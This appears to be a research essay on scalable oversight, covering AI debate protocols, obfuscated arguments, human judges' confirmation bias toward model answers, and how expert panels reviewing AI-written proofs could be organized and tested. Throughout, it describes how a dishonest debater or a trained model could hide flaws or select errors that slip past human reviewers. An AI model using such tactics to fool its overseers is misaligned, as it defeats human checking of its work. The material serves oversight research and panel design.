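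Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot feasibly calculate which. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest debater's proof must also contain an error somewhere. A judge might see through this argument by learning that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. Barnes and Christiano found no similar solution for the physics questions they studied.

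In two of their honest physics arguments, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and a judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims each have a 99 percent chance of being true, there is a 74 percent chance that all of them are true. At 96 percent each, that chance falls to 29 percent. Few judges can reliably tell whether a claim is 99 or 96 percent likely to be true, particularly outside their field.

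Mathematicians sometimes face the same problem. In one case, specialists told an editor that they doubted a result but had not yet found the error. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no success rate, so we don't know how often such arguments would fool a panel. Their debaters were people, and a stronger AI system might find more flaws, though its opponent might hide them better.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a theoretical solution. The second debater assigns probabilities to all the claims together instead of choosing a false one. For RSA-2048, it could give each claim a 50 percent chance of being true and say that they can't both be true, which is exactly what the honest debater knows. The rewards are designed so that the first debater gains very little by hiding a flaw. However, *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security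 Institute, lists trying the protocol with people as future work.

### Planning for judges who are wrong

If judges are systematically wrong about some questions, asking them again won't help. In 2025, UK AISI proposed designing debates that tolerate such errors. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may pick a set of questions and replace the judges' answers to them with his own, provided that the set is small enough:

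Pr(Bob replaces the answer to *x*) ≤ ε,

where *x* is a question drawn at random from an agreed collection. Alice can win only if her argument survives every set that Bob could pick. If her whole case depends on one judgment, Bob can replace it and she loses, even if she is right. She needs an argument that many separate judgments support.

This guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but the choice of questions is a more serious problem. Suppose judges are wrong about 1 percent of the questions people normally ask them. Trained debaters might ask a very different mix of questions, mostly from that 1 percent. This is the same selection effect as before, and the proposal acknowledges it.

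A reader also objected in the comments that the questions relevant to any one problem are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could replace every relevant answer and Alice could never win. This objection seems especially damaging for specialist work, because questions about one theorem in algebraic geometry surely make up less than 1 percent of what people ask experts.

Someone also has to choose ε. One suggestion in the comments is to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method would show how much human error a useful system can tolerate, but not how much error people actually make.

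### Are people checking the model or trusting it?

A person and an AI system can do well together even if the person never evaluates the system's reasoning. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model or people did alone. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise copied the model's.

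Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 percent of a set of four-option questions, and a model gets 70 percent right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would score about 48 percent alone by guessing the rest. If they copied the model's answers instead of guessing, they would score 79 percent, better than either alone, without assessing any arguments. Once the model can answer every question the person can, copying no longer gives the person a higher score than the model alone.

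The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on another task, where nobody had time to read the story.

Their own experiment tested more directly how well people check answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. The freelancers knew that the answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half the freelancers also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

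The model was right 75 percent of the time. Participants scored 73 percent with its suggestions and 74 percent without them, so they would have done about as well by always agreeing with the model. After doing their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

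Accuracy alone can't show how many errors these people caught. Someone who always agreed with the model would score 75 percent and catch none. Someone who rejected 10 percent of its right answers and 26 percent of its wrong ones would score 74 percent but be a much more useful reviewer.

The participants were not experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may be weaker in experts or with better protocols. In a smaller experiment in the longer version of the study (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. But an expert reading outside their field may be more like these freelancers than like a specialist, particularly if the system is usually right.

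### What experts find and when they agree

*FindTheFlaws*, the collection of worked solutions with errors marked by experts, also measures how well people identify those errors.

| Material | Human reviewers | Errors that people identified | Errors that the best AI model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to adversarially selected medical questions | One clinician | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 85% | 82% |
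| Sentences about Lojban | One expert | 87% | 87% |
| Flawed arguments about whether code works | Programmers | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on code for wrong reasons | Programmers | 26% | 40% |

We can't conclude that three clinicians are better than one, because the two medical tasks are very different and the surgery figure comes from only 39 flawed sentences. The last row is the most relevant to proofs. People often miss flawed reasoning when the conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues point out that experts disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments, so some of the misses may be differences of opinion. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

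Experts agree even less when there is no accepted answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed 49 percent of the time overall, but 68 percent of the time for judgments that a researcher had made with strong confidence.

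The researchers then kept only pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher out of five, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference in these pairs 77 percent of the time. A more common measure gives 83 percent but covers only 50 pairs. The best AI model agreed 60 percent of the time. These figures all measure agreement rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposed research.

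Baig and colleagues also examined why researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. But 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques would work, and 21 percent from different priorities. Discussion might produce agreement on those questions without making anyone more accurate.

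*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) did compare experts' predictions with known outcomes. Groups of five researchers predicted which of two ideas in their area had worked better, and their majority vote was right for 48.9 percent of 45 pairs. The sample is small, and predicting an experiment's result is harder than checking an argument, but voting did not make these specialists reliable.

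### The case for panels

A varied panel is less likely to approve a flawed argument. If each of five reviewers is blind to 30 percent of the kinds of error that a model might make, and their blind spots are unrelated, only about 0.2 percent of those kinds will escape all five. A probabilist, for example, will often catch an error that a number theorist misses. If the panel approves hardly any flawed arguments, giving correct ones may become the easiest way for a model to win approval.

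Carro and colleagues found some evidence that combining judges helps. When groups voted and gave more weight to confident members, their accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent after a debate, the best result among the methods tested with people. An opponent can also make up for a judge's limitations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training with a weaker AI judge that saw an extra rebuttal produced a model nearly as accurate as training with a stronger judge that did not.

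A developer can also train a model with one panel and test it with another. If the second panel's verdicts never influence training, the model can't learn that panel's particular weaknesses. Journal review works partly because an author similarly can't learn much about an anonymous referee.

The alternatives to expert panels also need people. Someone has to confirm that a formal statement means what it should, and no software can decide whether a safety experiment measures the right thing. If people must make these judgments, it is better to organize several of them carefully than to rely on whoever is available.

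### The case against panels

Even a few blind spots in a panel can matter when an AI system can write thousands of arguments. If 0.2 percent of its flawed arguments get past the panel, that is about ten in every 5,000, and training will favor whatever those ten have in common. Experts also share some blind spots, as the long acceptance of Kempe's proof shows.

Variety also helps least on technical steps that few members understand, which is where it matters most. If only one of five members understands a step, the other four can't catch an error in it, even though all five sign off. Three specialists per step would help, but for a new argument that spans several fields, those people may not exist.

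Human knowledge also becomes less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games. Debate did best, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Bowkis and colleagues add that making a very capable AI system safe may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. A panel that approved such an argument would give everyone else false confidence, which could be worse than admitting that nobody had checked it.

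A panel's ability to withstand selection therefore depends less on its size than on how many members can judge each step. If usually only one can, the calculation with five unrelated blind spots doesn't apply. The case for a separate test panel is stronger because it holds even when the members are fallible. But a flaw that exploits a belief shared by all experts will still get past both panels.

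### Designing a panel

These arguments suggest that a developer should first divide the argument under review by the knowledge each step requires, then find at least two people qualified to check each part on which the conclusion depends. A broad job title isn't enough to show that someone is qualified. Even for AI safety researchers, Baig and colleagues recommend organizing future judgments around narrower areas of expertise.

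A separate reviewer should be responsible for the interfaces between parts. The reviewers of each part can list every result that another part uses, with its conditions, and the interface reviewer can check each use against the list. In the invented proof about whole numbers, the part's reviewers would write "odd numbers only" next to the estimate. The interface reviewer would need very little number theory to see that the probability argument uses the estimate without this condition.

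Panel members should record their judgments before discussing them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion after a debate left people's accuracy essentially unchanged, at 63 percent before and 62 percent after. Among identical AI judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Discussion can still correct a misreading, as in *TASTE*, but organizers should keep the original votes so that a lone correct objection isn't lost.

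Organizers can estimate a panel's detection rate by planting known errors among the real arguments. If members find 24 of 40, the estimated rate is 60 percent, with a margin of about 15 points either way. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. UK AISI's agenda notes that people find it difficult to sustain attention when nearly everything they see is fine. The organizers should also include sound arguments to count false alarms. They should tell members about the planted errors before anyone acts on the reviews.

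A test with ordinary planted errors will overstate how well the panel catches errors if selection has removed similar ones from the real arguments. A fairer test would use errors that have already fooled people. The organizers could take a random sample of arguments the panel approved and pay for a much slower check, such as a formal proof or an independent derivation. They could then use any errors they find to test new reviewers.

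Panel members also need to be able to say "I cannot judge this". When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 percent, but only 28 percent of the judgments remained. In *TASTE*, fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence. Organizers who allow abstentions will therefore need many more reviewers.

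If an abstention counts as approval, training rewards the model for being incomprehensible, but if it counts as rejection, the model loses credit for correct work that is difficult. The organizers could instead ask the model for a clearer explanation, send the step to another specialist, and withhold approval until somebody can judge it.

### An experiment on distance from the field

An experiment could measure how quickly reviewers' ability to detect errors falls as proofs get further from their own field. It would use 24 research proofs of about ten pages each, eight from each of three mathematical topics. Each topic should have enough active researchers to recruit 40 specialists. The proofs should be unpublished so that reviewers can't look up corrections.

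Each proof would have three versions. The first would be sound. The second would contain a single fatal error of a kind that authors have made in practice, with the later steps rewritten to agree with it. The third would contain a single fatal error that a separate panel of mathematicians had missed. An AI system would write many flawed versions, and the researchers would keep one that the panel had approved. Using only one error per flawed proof would prevent reviewers from lowering their detection rate by finding a few errors and then no longer looking for others.

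| Reviewers | Distance from the proof | Proofs per person | Reviews of flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mathematicians | Their own topic | One flawed, one sound | 120 |
| The same 120 mathematicians | Another of the three topics | One flawed, one sound | 120 |
| 120 physicists and theoretical computer scientists | Another discipline | One flawed, one sound | 120 |

The same mathematicians would read proofs inside and outside their topic, so differences in ability and care wouldn't distort that comparison. Every reviewer would read either two or four different proofs in random order, with eight hours for each. They wouldn't know how many were flawed. The 720 reviews would take 5,760 hours, about as long as reading all of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts once. Screening the selected errors would take additional time.

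If specialists find half of the errors and mathematicians from another topic find 30 percent, an experiment of this size has about a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. This estimate assumes the reviews are independent, but some proofs will be harder than others for everyone, so the true chance may be lower. Recchia and colleagues needed only 106 people for similar power because each person answered 48 questions, but 48 proofs are too many to expect one person to referee.

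The main outcome would be whether a reviewer names the false step and explains why it fails. Two specialists who don't know the reviewer's background would grade each report. The researchers would also count false alarms in the sound proofs and record which steps reviewers said they couldn't judge.

Half of the flawed proofs in every group would contain ordinary errors and half selected ones, giving 180 reviews of each kind. If reviewers catch 40 percent of ordinary errors and 25 percent of selected ones, the experiment has a nearly 90 percent chance of showing the difference, again if the reviews are independent.
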